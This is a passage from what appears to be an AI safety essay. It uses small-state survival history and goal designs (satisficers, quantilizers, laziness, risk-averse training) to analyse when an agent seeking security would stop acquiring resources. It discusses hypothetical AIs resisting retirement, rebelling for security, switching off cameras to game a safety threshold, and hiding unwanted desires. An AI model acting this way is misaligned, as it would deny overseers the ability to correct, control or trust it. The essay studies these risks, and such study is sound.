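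Later operations reached even more machines. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that ten countries took down 1,025 servers worldwide. In one week of June 2026, the same effort disabled another 326 servers and 142 web addresses, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helped coordinate these operations. Its figures count what the authorities seized and don't account for anything that later came back.

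An agent can't measure its safety by counting the countries it operates in. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) reports that authorities from only eight countries took part in an operation against a service that allegedly offered criminals internet connections in 102 countries.

Whether governments act together depends partly on what the AI does. They have cooperated against criminals despite their disagreements, and an AI that seized steel would give them a much stronger reason to do so. An AI that quietly guarded one car might never lead them to cooperate.

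### What has to survive?

Error correction is best at preserving a file. A disk in a vault can keep a file for years without electricity, but it can't guard a car. A running system is harder to preserve because information held during a computation decays and needs active maintenance (Gács, 1986). If every running copy fails and a stored one survives, someone or something still has to start it, and a rival could repaint the car before that happens.

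Preserving the agent's goal is harder still, because error correction doesn't stop an AI's values from shifting as it learns. Resetting copies to their original state, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, only partly solves this. If the world has changed a lot, a fresh copy must learn many new facts before it can judge an unclear case, and its conclusions might depend on the order in which it hears the arguments. The institution could start several copies, brief each one differently and compare their answers. This would reduce the problem but not remove it.

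Copying the AI does not copy the car it guards. If the car has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year however well the AI guards it, a thousand more copies of the AI in other countries would not lower that chance.

### Too many copies

Each additional copy also gives thieves another place to steal from. A thief who takes one copy can search it at leisure for a flaw that all the others share. Suppose each site has a 0.001 chance of theft, beta is 1 per cent, and the agent considers theft as bad as losing every copy:

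| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance of at least one theft | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.0108 | 0.0020 | 0.0128 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0060 | 0.0070 |

With these numbers, the agent should stop at three copies even if making more took no resources. By contrast, an agent adding roofs against hail never has a reason to stop if it has no other use for the steel. Each added copy also raises the chance that one will turn into a rival, which is another reason to keep the number small.

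For stored data, the agent can largely avoid the trade-off. It could divide a file into ten pieces so that any three are enough to rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. If the pieces fail independently, with the same chances of loss and theft as before, the risk that the file is lost or a thief reads it is about one in two million. There would still be a risk of about one in a thousand that some event destroys every piece at once.

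A running copy doesn't have this protection, because it needs the whole program to work. The agent could keep most of its copies as divided files and run only a few, but then an attacker could leave the car unguarded by stopping only those few.

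## How do small states stay secure beside stronger neighbours?

An agent can't outbuild a rival strong enough to stop all its running copies, so it depends on the rival having some reason not to stop them. Many small states have been in a similar position for generations. Uruguay couldn't win a war against Brazil, and it spends little trying to change that.

A strong neighbour has a reason to attack when it expects more from conquest than from peace. Suppose an invasion would succeed with probability p, bring in G and cost the invader C, while leaving the small state alone is worth B. The neighbour attacks only if

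p·G − C > B

Suppose p is 0.9, G is 10, C is 5 and B is 1. Then pG − C is 4, which is more than B, so the neighbour attacks. If the small state mines its bridges and ports so that an invader would gain only 6, pG − C falls to 0.4. The neighbour now does better by staying at home, although it would still have a 90% chance of winning.

This kind of safety can fade as the neighbour gets stronger, because C tends to fall. If C fell to 0.5, the invasion would be worth 4.9 even with the bridges mined. A state with nothing its neighbour wants would be safe however strong the neighbour became, but few states can arrange that.

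### Making conquest expensive

During the Second World War, Switzerland mobilised more than 400,000 soldiers from a population of about four million. In 1940 it moved much of its army into the Alps, where it would be hard to defeat, though this left most Swiss cities exposed. The army also prepared to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that Germany used to send coal to Italy. Germany planned an invasion but never carried it out. It's hard to say how much credit the army deserves, because Switzerland also sold Germany weapons and bought its gold, which made peace more valuable to Germany.

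Finland's defences failed to prevent an attack but probably saved the country. The Soviet Union, which had about 45 times Finland's population, invaded in November 1939, and within days Stalin recognised a puppet government for Finland. By March 1940 about 25,000 Finns and at least 125,000 Soviet soldiers had died, and he dropped the puppet government and made peace with the real one. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory. A defence can deter only an attacker who knows about it, and the Soviet leaders had badly underestimated C.

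Singapore has no mountains or forests to retreat to. It introduced conscription in 1967, two years after it left Malaysia, and its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, said he wanted the country to be like a poisonous shrimp, which a bigger fish would regret eating. Nobody has attacked it since, though perhaps nobody wanted to. It has kept buying better aircraft and submarines as its neighbours modernised, so the strength it needs seems to depend on theirs.

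### Allies and their promises

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have about six million people between them and couldn't hold off the Russian army alone for long. In 2004 they joined NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Since 2017 other members have kept troops there, so an invader would have to fight soldiers from larger countries from the start.

Unreliable allies can still deter an invasion. In the example above, suppose the neighbour's losses from invading would be 5 if the allies stayed out and 50 if they fought. A 10 per cent chance that they fight raises its expected losses to 9.5, which is more than the 9 it expects to gain.

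But an attacker can look for a step so small that the allies won't fight over it. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but at Munich in September 1938 it agreed to let Germany take the border regions, which held most of the country's fortifications. Six months later, Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands without a battle.

### Giving way and being useful

Finland spent the Cold War trying to make peace more attractive to the Soviet Union than conquest. In a 1948 treaty, it promised to fight back if Germany or its allies attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. It stayed out of NATO, and its politicians learned not to criticise Moscow in public. Finland kept its elections, its market economy and its army, but it lost some control over its own affairs. In 1958, Soviet displeasure helped bring down a Finnish government after four months in office.

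The Baltic states had made concessions earlier, with a much worse result. In the autumn of 1939, each let the Soviet Union station troops on its territory. The following June, the Soviet Union demanded new governments and sent in many more soldiers. None of the three states fought, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed them all. Their concessions had made conquest easier because Soviet troops were already inside. Finland also had to lease the Soviet Union a base near Helsinki, until 1956. But Finland had fought two wars against the Soviet Union before granting the lease, so Soviet leaders knew how hard an occupation might be.

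Siam, now Thailand, survived because it was useful to Britain and France as a buffer between British Burma to its west and French Indochina to its east. In 1896 the two empires agreed to keep their armies out of central Siam. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, adds that European powers could gain influence in places like Siam through trade, which made the land itself less worth fighting over. Siam still had to give up large outlying territories to both empires.

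### How often states have died

Most of these states survived, and looking only at survivors can make any strategy look good. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the states that didn't survive. Nearly half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist.

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so each state's average chance of disappearing was about 0.5 per cent a year. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

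Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, explains that each rival fears the other will seize the buffer and become stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This is Fearon's commitment problem with a third party as the victim. Suppose each rival gets 3 if both spare the buffer, 2 if it seizes the buffer first, and 0 if the other does. Both would prefer the buffer to survive, but either will seize it if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other is about to.

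Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of exam notes on the 2004 article, gives more detailed figures, which are second-hand. By its count, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them by force. (Fazal's later estimate of a quarter is higher, probably because she counted more states.) Buffers had about 2.4 times the hazard of violent death that other states had, and after 1945 the hazard was only about 6 per cent of what it had been. If we take 0.5 per cent as the starting point, these ratios give:

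| State | Hazard per year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not a buffer, before 1945 | 0.5% | 61% |
| Buffer, before 1945 | 1.2% | 30% |
| Not a buffer, after 1945 | 0.03% | 97% |
| Buffer, after 1945 | 0.07% | 93% |

Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Lemke (2025), who also counted groups that control territory without diplomatic recognition in *How States Die*, found none. States that won conflicts didn't survive longer either. Armies may still help, since states in dangerous places tend to arm more heavily, which could hide much of the benefit. The evidence that buffer states are in greater danger looks stronger. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, considers whether territorial disputes might explain both why some states are buffers and why they die, and still finds strong support for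 the buffer effect.

Trade was not enough to save states either. According to Fazal, African and Asian states with commercial treaties died more often in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted the colonial powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered both.

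Belgium had much better guarantees. In an 1839 treaty, the great powers on both sides of it promised to respect its neutrality. Germany invaded anyway in August 1914 to get around the French border fortresses. Belgium's wealth had little to do with it, so destroying that wealth wouldn't have removed the reason to invade. Britain entered the war partly because Germany had broken the promise. The invasion therefore did Germany serious harm, but most of Belgium still spent four years under occupation.

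About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance made a return more likely. Belgium was free again in 1918, but the Baltic states did not regain independence until 1991.

### Does the rule against conquest still hold?

Fazal attributes much of the improvement after 1945 to a norm against conquest, the taking of another state's territory by force. The United Nations Charter includes this norm. In her article *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, reposted by Almendron, she also lists nuclear weapons and increased trade among the causes of the long peace. She points out that powerful states still wanted buffers but replaced governments instead of redrawing borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. The fall in state deaths therefore exaggerates how safe small states became.

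Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm against conquest caused its decline. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained common. The attacker typically seizes a small area with few people and no garrison, then tries to avoid a war. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression that could start a war but have no general objection to moving borders. If so, a small state is protected by its neighbour's fear of war, and it would be less protected if the neighbour became strong enough to have nothing to fear.

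Russia's behaviour fits both accounts. When it took Crimea in 2014, it sent soldiers without insignia and appealed to self-determination. Fazal told E-International Relations (*Tanisha Fazal*, 2014) that Russia was chipping away at the norm while spending resources to appear to obey the law. Russia would not have bothered if it had thought the norm meant nothing. But in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in September, as the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator records, it declared several Ukrainian regions part of Russia.

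When a state breaks the norm against conquest, how other states respond may matter more than the violation. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. No coalition has done the same for Ukraine, because Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. Ukraine has received weapons, and Russia has faced sanctions, but a rule that others enforce fully only against weak offenders gives small states the least protection against powerful neighbours, where they need it most. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as "crumbling" and warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer.

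The United States, the main supporter of the norm against conquest, has also become less dependable. Fazal argued in *State Death* that the norm depends on American power and preferences. Goettlich notes that an American president has since threatened to take over Canada, Gaza, Greenland and the Panama Canal.

Goettlich expects the rule against conquest to change rather than disappear, and gives an example from the nineteenth century. Between 1815 and 1914, European empires that called themselves civilised conquered no colonial territory from one another, but took land by force from people they considered barbarous. A rule against conquest can therefore hold firmly among the states it covers without protecting anyone else. It can also fail when those states fight over something larger. When war began in 1914, German, British and Belgian officials tried to keep their African colonies neutral,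 but London opposed the attempt and it failed.

Some governments that believed in the norm against conquest felt less need for defences. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from guarding against invaders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to keep the country's borders and concentrated on enriching himself. His case shows that a ruler can stop buying defences when something else removes the threat.

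### What could protect a software agent?

Mountains and forests slow down any army that crosses them. Encryption similarly slows down anyone trying to read a software agent's secrets, but an attacker can reach the red car without breaking the encryption. Finland's winter and forests also gave Stalin three months to count his losses and change his mind, but an attack on a data centre could be over before the attacker had lost anything.

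Small AIs could form alliances for the same reason small states do. NATO's members defend Estonia partly because each would be less safe if the alliance broke its promise. Similarly, a rival that got away with repainting one AI's car might move on to another AI's greenhouse. AIs might trust one another more than governments do if they could inspect one another's programs, though nobody can yet reliably work out an AI's intentions that way. An alliance wouldn't protect its members from a rival far stronger than all of them together. For now, people would probably be the red-car AI's most useful allies, since they run the police and would give up very little by protecting one car.

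Finland also benefited from the Soviet Union's other priorities. In the summer of 1944, the Soviets needed their divisions for the advance on Germany, and those in Finland couldn't take part. A rival AI might have to make similar choices while chips and electricity are scarce. This protection seems the least likely to last, because an AI that could build as many machines as it wanted would no longer have to choose.

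Software can destroy what a conqueror wants much more easily than the Swiss army could. An agent can make everything it has stored unreadable by erasing one encryption key, so a rival that wants its knowledge would do better to pay for it. The threat wouldn't deter a rival that wants the agent's land, metal or chips, and a much more capable rival may have nothing to learn from the agent. Like Siam, the agent could still try to be worth more if left alone, by doing useful work for several parties and asking for little in return.

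Shared rules look most promising for an AI with a small goal, if somebody enforces them. An ordinary car is safe from most people who are stronger than its owner, because courts and police protect property. A person or company could own the red car on the AI's behalf. It is less clear that a rule made by powerful AIs would cover weaker ones. The European empires' rule suggests it might leave out both weaker AIs and people.

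### Accepting the risk

Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948. Armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua later that month, and another force invaded in 1955. The Organization of American States helped end both conflicts, and Costa Rica still has no army. Its governments evidently accepted some risk of another invasion because they had better uses for the money, in line with Baldwin's stopping rule.

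Other small states accept a risk because they can't remove it. Estonia would remain weaker than Russia even if every adult joined the army. The red-car AI has no schools to pay for, so Costa Rica's reason wouldn't apply to it, but Estonia's could. If no amount of steel would stop its strongest rival, and collecting steel might provoke an attack, the AI does best to avoid attention and accept the danger.

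That restraint lasts only while the AI sees no safer option. Finland stayed out of NATO for more than seventy years, and before 2022 only about a quarter of Finns wanted to join. Within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, about three quarters did, and Finland became a member in April 2023. An AI that had shown restraint for decades could change course even faster if it thought its rivals had become more dangerous, or if it found a way to overpower them.

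## Which kinds of goal would let an agent stop?

Costa Rica's choice to do without an army suggests that what an agent wants can matter as much as what threatens it. The red-car AI wants only one thing, wants it forever, and does not count anything it takes as a loss. Changing these features one at a time shows which of them keep it building.

### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline rules out distant threats and limits how much an agent can collect, but it doesn't make the agent content with less. Suppose the car only has to be red at noon tomorrow. A rival who needs ten years to build a weapon is no threat to that goal, and after noon the AI has nothing left to guard. Until then, it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it will use any free steel it can get.

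An agent that discounts the future never stops caring about it entirely, but it cares less about later years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an outcome 200 years away matters about 0.00006 times as much (1/1.05^200) as the same outcome today. Bostrom objected that such an agent also cares less about the later downsides of protecting itself. That is right when the downsides and benefits arrive at about the same time, but a bid for power usually brings the danger first and the safety afterwards.

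The agent on Fiammenghi's curve faces a choice of this kind. It can stay where it is, or cross to a safer position at a 20 per cent risk of destruction. If it cares equally about every year, it crosses when it is planning for more than about 116 years. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, it stays, even though it wants the car red forever, because staying is worth the equivalent of 20.2 years of a red car and crossing is worth only 17.7. It would cross only if its discount rate were below about 0.8 per cent.

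Deadlines and discounting also reduce ordinary spending on defence. An earlier example had an agent that gave up a thousandth of each period's value for each unit of defence, on the exponential curve. With one-year periods and the same spending every year, its best choices are:

| What the agent cares about | Units of defence per year | Share of each year's value given up |
|---|---|---|
| All future years equally | 999 | 99.9% |
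| All future years, discounted at 5% | 7.6 | 0.8% |
| The next 100 years equally | 8.5 | 0.9% |
| The next 10 years equally | 6.1 | 0.6% |

If defence costs the agent nothing, every figure in the middle column becomes unlimited.

### A cost on resources or side effects

Designers could try to give an AI a reason to limit its effort. In *Laziness in AI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests making an AI prefer plans that use less energy or take less computation to work out. People might also find the simpler plans easier to understand and react to.

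Much depends on which resources the AI has to count. If it counts only the electricity it uses itself, it can keep its count low by having someone else's machines build the wall. If it counts all the steel that anyone loses because of its plans, it gains nothing by delegating, but its designers then have to define which losses it caused.

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) lists conditions for an agent with little effect on the world. It shouldn't have large impacts for small gains, and it shouldn't give much help to another agent that pursues the same goal without limit. It also shouldn't effectively resist an agent that wants the opposite. This last condition would limit the red-car AI's demand for security, but only by making it a poor guard, since it would have to let a determined rival repaint the car.

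### A threshold

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set threshold. If the red-car AI only has to be 99 per cent sure that the car stays red this year, locking the car in a garage may be enough, but conquering the surrounding county may also meet the threshold, and the AI would accept either plan.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer might rewrite itself as a maximiser, an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected score. A maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure. If finding a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a maximiser, which then finds the plan.

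A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and then ten if it turns down the nine. The satisficer knows it would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the ten, so it would expect nine.

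Another commenter thought Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. A 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of ten paperclips, so it meets a target of nine even though the agent will almost certainly make none. If each outcome's score instead stops rising at nine paperclips, the gamble is nearly worthless and the agent makes nine. But the agent is now a maximiser with a limited score, and Armstrong noted that it might keep recounting its paperclips, like the AI in Bostrom's example.

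Thresholds are also less useful against rivals than against hail, because an agent that must stay above a threshold has to keep arming as its rival grows. If its designers require its confidence that it is secure never to fall below 99 per cent, it could comply by switching off its cameras once it reaches that level, so that it never sees evidence of new threats.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

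Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does distinguish between locking a car in a garage and conquering a county to protect it. Her "quantilizer" starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from, say, the best tenth. People guarding a car usually lock it up or install a camera and almost never conquer a county, so the quantilizer is unlikely to do so either.

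Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and q the share from which the quantilizer chooses. It then takes action a with a probability of at most

γ(a)/q

If C(a) is the harm from action a, and is never negative, the expected harm is at most

(1/q)·Σγ(a)·C(a)

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of actions causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of copying the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limits as 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. If one person in a million would do something disastrous to protect the car, a quantilizer using the top tenth has at most a one in 100,000 chance of doing it. Its designers don't need to know in advance which actions are disastrous.

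The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes many choices. If a takeover requires 20 choices, and the quantilizer can make each one ten times as likely as a person would, the whole sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions, but it assumes the costs are independent.

The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. A quantilizer that learned about security from car owners would probably buy a lock, whereas one that learned from great powers might start an arms race. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) adds that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions do much better than the rest. Otherwise, imitating the base distribution is usually better. If a new rival could defeat every ordinary defence, the red-car AI would probably lose its car.

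### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

A well-chosen goal helps only if someone can get an AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could make a very capable AI reliably content with little effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they imagine a lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant and can then stay lazy while the servant works without limit. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" itself of laziness if that took little effort.

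They also think people often look unambitious because they have few options. Someone who claims to have no great plans might still accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Likewise, an AI that leaves the world alone while changing it is hard might behave differently once changing it becomes easy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to be lazy would produce only "a surface patch", which would fail as developers pushed the AI to solve harder problems. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a judgement about future systems, based on what they see as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and no experiment has yet settled it.

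Companies may not want lazy AIs. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* notes that laboratories have already retrained models that seemed a little lazy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He thinks OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If he is right, one easily satisfied AI would do little to protect people from the next.

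The servant argument works well against an AI that dislikes its own effort. It is weaker against an AI that dislikes the result, such as other people losing their steel, because that AI would object just as much if a servant took the steel. MIRI gives a similar reply for quantilizers, which would rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser if doing so were very unusual under the base distribution. The red-car AI also has a selfish reason to be cautious, since a powerful servant might become a rival.

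The commercial argument applies more strongly to some kinds of laziness than to others. A customer who wants a cure for cancer needs an AI that persists with the research, but has no obvious use for one that persists in protecting itself. It is uncertain whether training can produce one kind of persistence without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think useful work is hard to separate from perseverance, and that separating them gets harder as tasks become more complicated.

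### Giving an AI what it wants

Another approach is to assume that training will leave AIs with some unintended wants and try to satisfy those that take few resources. Redwood Research compares these wants to hunger, which makes people steal when they can't eat honestly but is otherwise compatible with being a good person. For example, if an AI wants a high score from its grader, its developers could give it one as long as nobody catches it undermining them.

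To find out how much is enough, the developers offer the AI a choice between a modest outcome for certain and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the achievable outcome it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral one. They adjust the modest outcome until the AI is roughly indifferent, then provide it throughout the AI's work. If the AI has only such wants, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is more than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing that outcome. An AI that is 90 per cent confident in them would need a chance of success above 89 per cent.

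A wish for security can be harder to test in this way. If an AI wants its developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently, they can't honestly run many trials with different outcomes, because they will either store the weights or not. They would have to rely on the AI's own reports or on hypothetical choices. But storage takes few resources, so this kind of security might be easy to provide.

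Redwood's author concedes that a satisfied AI might try less hard. A more serious drawback is that satisfying an AI's modest wants could leave its more ambitious ones in control of its behavior. If an AI is nine tenths reward-seeking and one tenth power-seeking, giving it all the reward it wants may free it to concentrate on power. The author also doesn't expect the approach to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

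The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose changing how much AIs value additional resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training an AI to value wealth w, in dollars, as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Each further dollar is then worth less than the last, and no fortune is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability s, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability p. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, the smallest payment that prevents the rebellion is

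(1/α)·ln(p/(p − s))

This comes to about $394 in total when α is 0.01, s is 50 per cent and p is 51 per cent. That is roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

No payment works if s is greater than p. The risk-averse AI is then much like the red-car AI, because it cares little about extra wealth and a great deal about the probability of keeping what it has. If it thought people might break their promise and was certain it could overpower them, it would rebel for security. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method won't restrain AIs that are nearly certain to win. They hope earlier, weaker AIs would take the money, reveal any bad motives and help to align the later ones.

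A very risk-averse AI could also misbehave on a small scale, for example by stealing $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of doing honest work with a 51 per cent chance of paying $394. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI, with α = 0.01, would choose the honest work.

Thornley and MacAskill are more optimistic about training than Yudkowsky and Soares. Trainers can calculate which gamble a risk-averse AI should choose, so they can reward it accurately, and many degrees of risk aversion would work. In one experiment they cite, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. In their group's early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. But those were tests, and nobody can safely train an AI on real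 chances to take over the world. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Risk averse AIs* finds it somewhat implausible that the training would generalise as hoped in an AI with seriously bad motives.

Training for risk aversion can also increase models' preference for immediate reward. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found this effect in tests of twelve constitutions, written descriptions of the character an AI should have, along with three controls. The researchers advise against using the training as a safety measure until they understand what causes the effect. Short-sightedness works like a deadline, but Redwood's author warns that such preferences may be unstable and could turn into longer-term ones while the AI is in use.

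### What current models choose

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how nine models handle gambles. In the basic test, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers look for the sure payment at which the model switches. On their scale, a model that cares only about the average payoff switches at about 9.5, and a more cautious one switches at a lower figure. They also varied who would receive the tokens:

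| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

In another version, the model's tokens determined how much extra computing power, in GPU cores, it would receive for future tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 changed their choices when the cores were for themselves, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't. Across all the consequences tested, including money for people, 18 of the 20 reliable changes were towards caution.

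A model that is quickly satisfied should prefer a sure payment, so the figures near 9.5 show little sign of satiation. But the amounts were small, and the models may just have been doing arithmetic. Older OpenAI models were more cautious, with GPT-4.1 switching at 7.57. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models have moved towards 9.5 because they more often calculate the average payoff. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that chooses cautiously because it dislikes risk from one that does so because it has no use for more tokens.

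Models behaved more clearly when the question involved a threshold. When a low outcome would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, some models treated avoiding it as an absolute rule, even when that lowered the average payoff. Rewording the question hardly changed their answers. They were much less consistent when a low outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips.

Evidence about whether models want to continue existing is weaker. Redwood mentions that some models may prefer not to be retired by their developers. But when Redwood offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a sure donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, the model denied having any lasting desire for reward or continued existence. There were only two trials, one badly designed, and a model might deny a desire it thinks people would disapprove of.

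Mikaelson and colleagues' results for larger sums suggest that developers would find it hard to set a price for cooperation. They offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5 per cent less than the average when it was $10, and about 15 per cent less when it was $10 million. In Thornley and MacAskill's formula, the smaller gamble implies an α of about 0.04 and the larger one about 0.00000013. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning a rebellion and is 51 per cent confident of being paid, its price is about $100 using the first α and about $30 million using the second.
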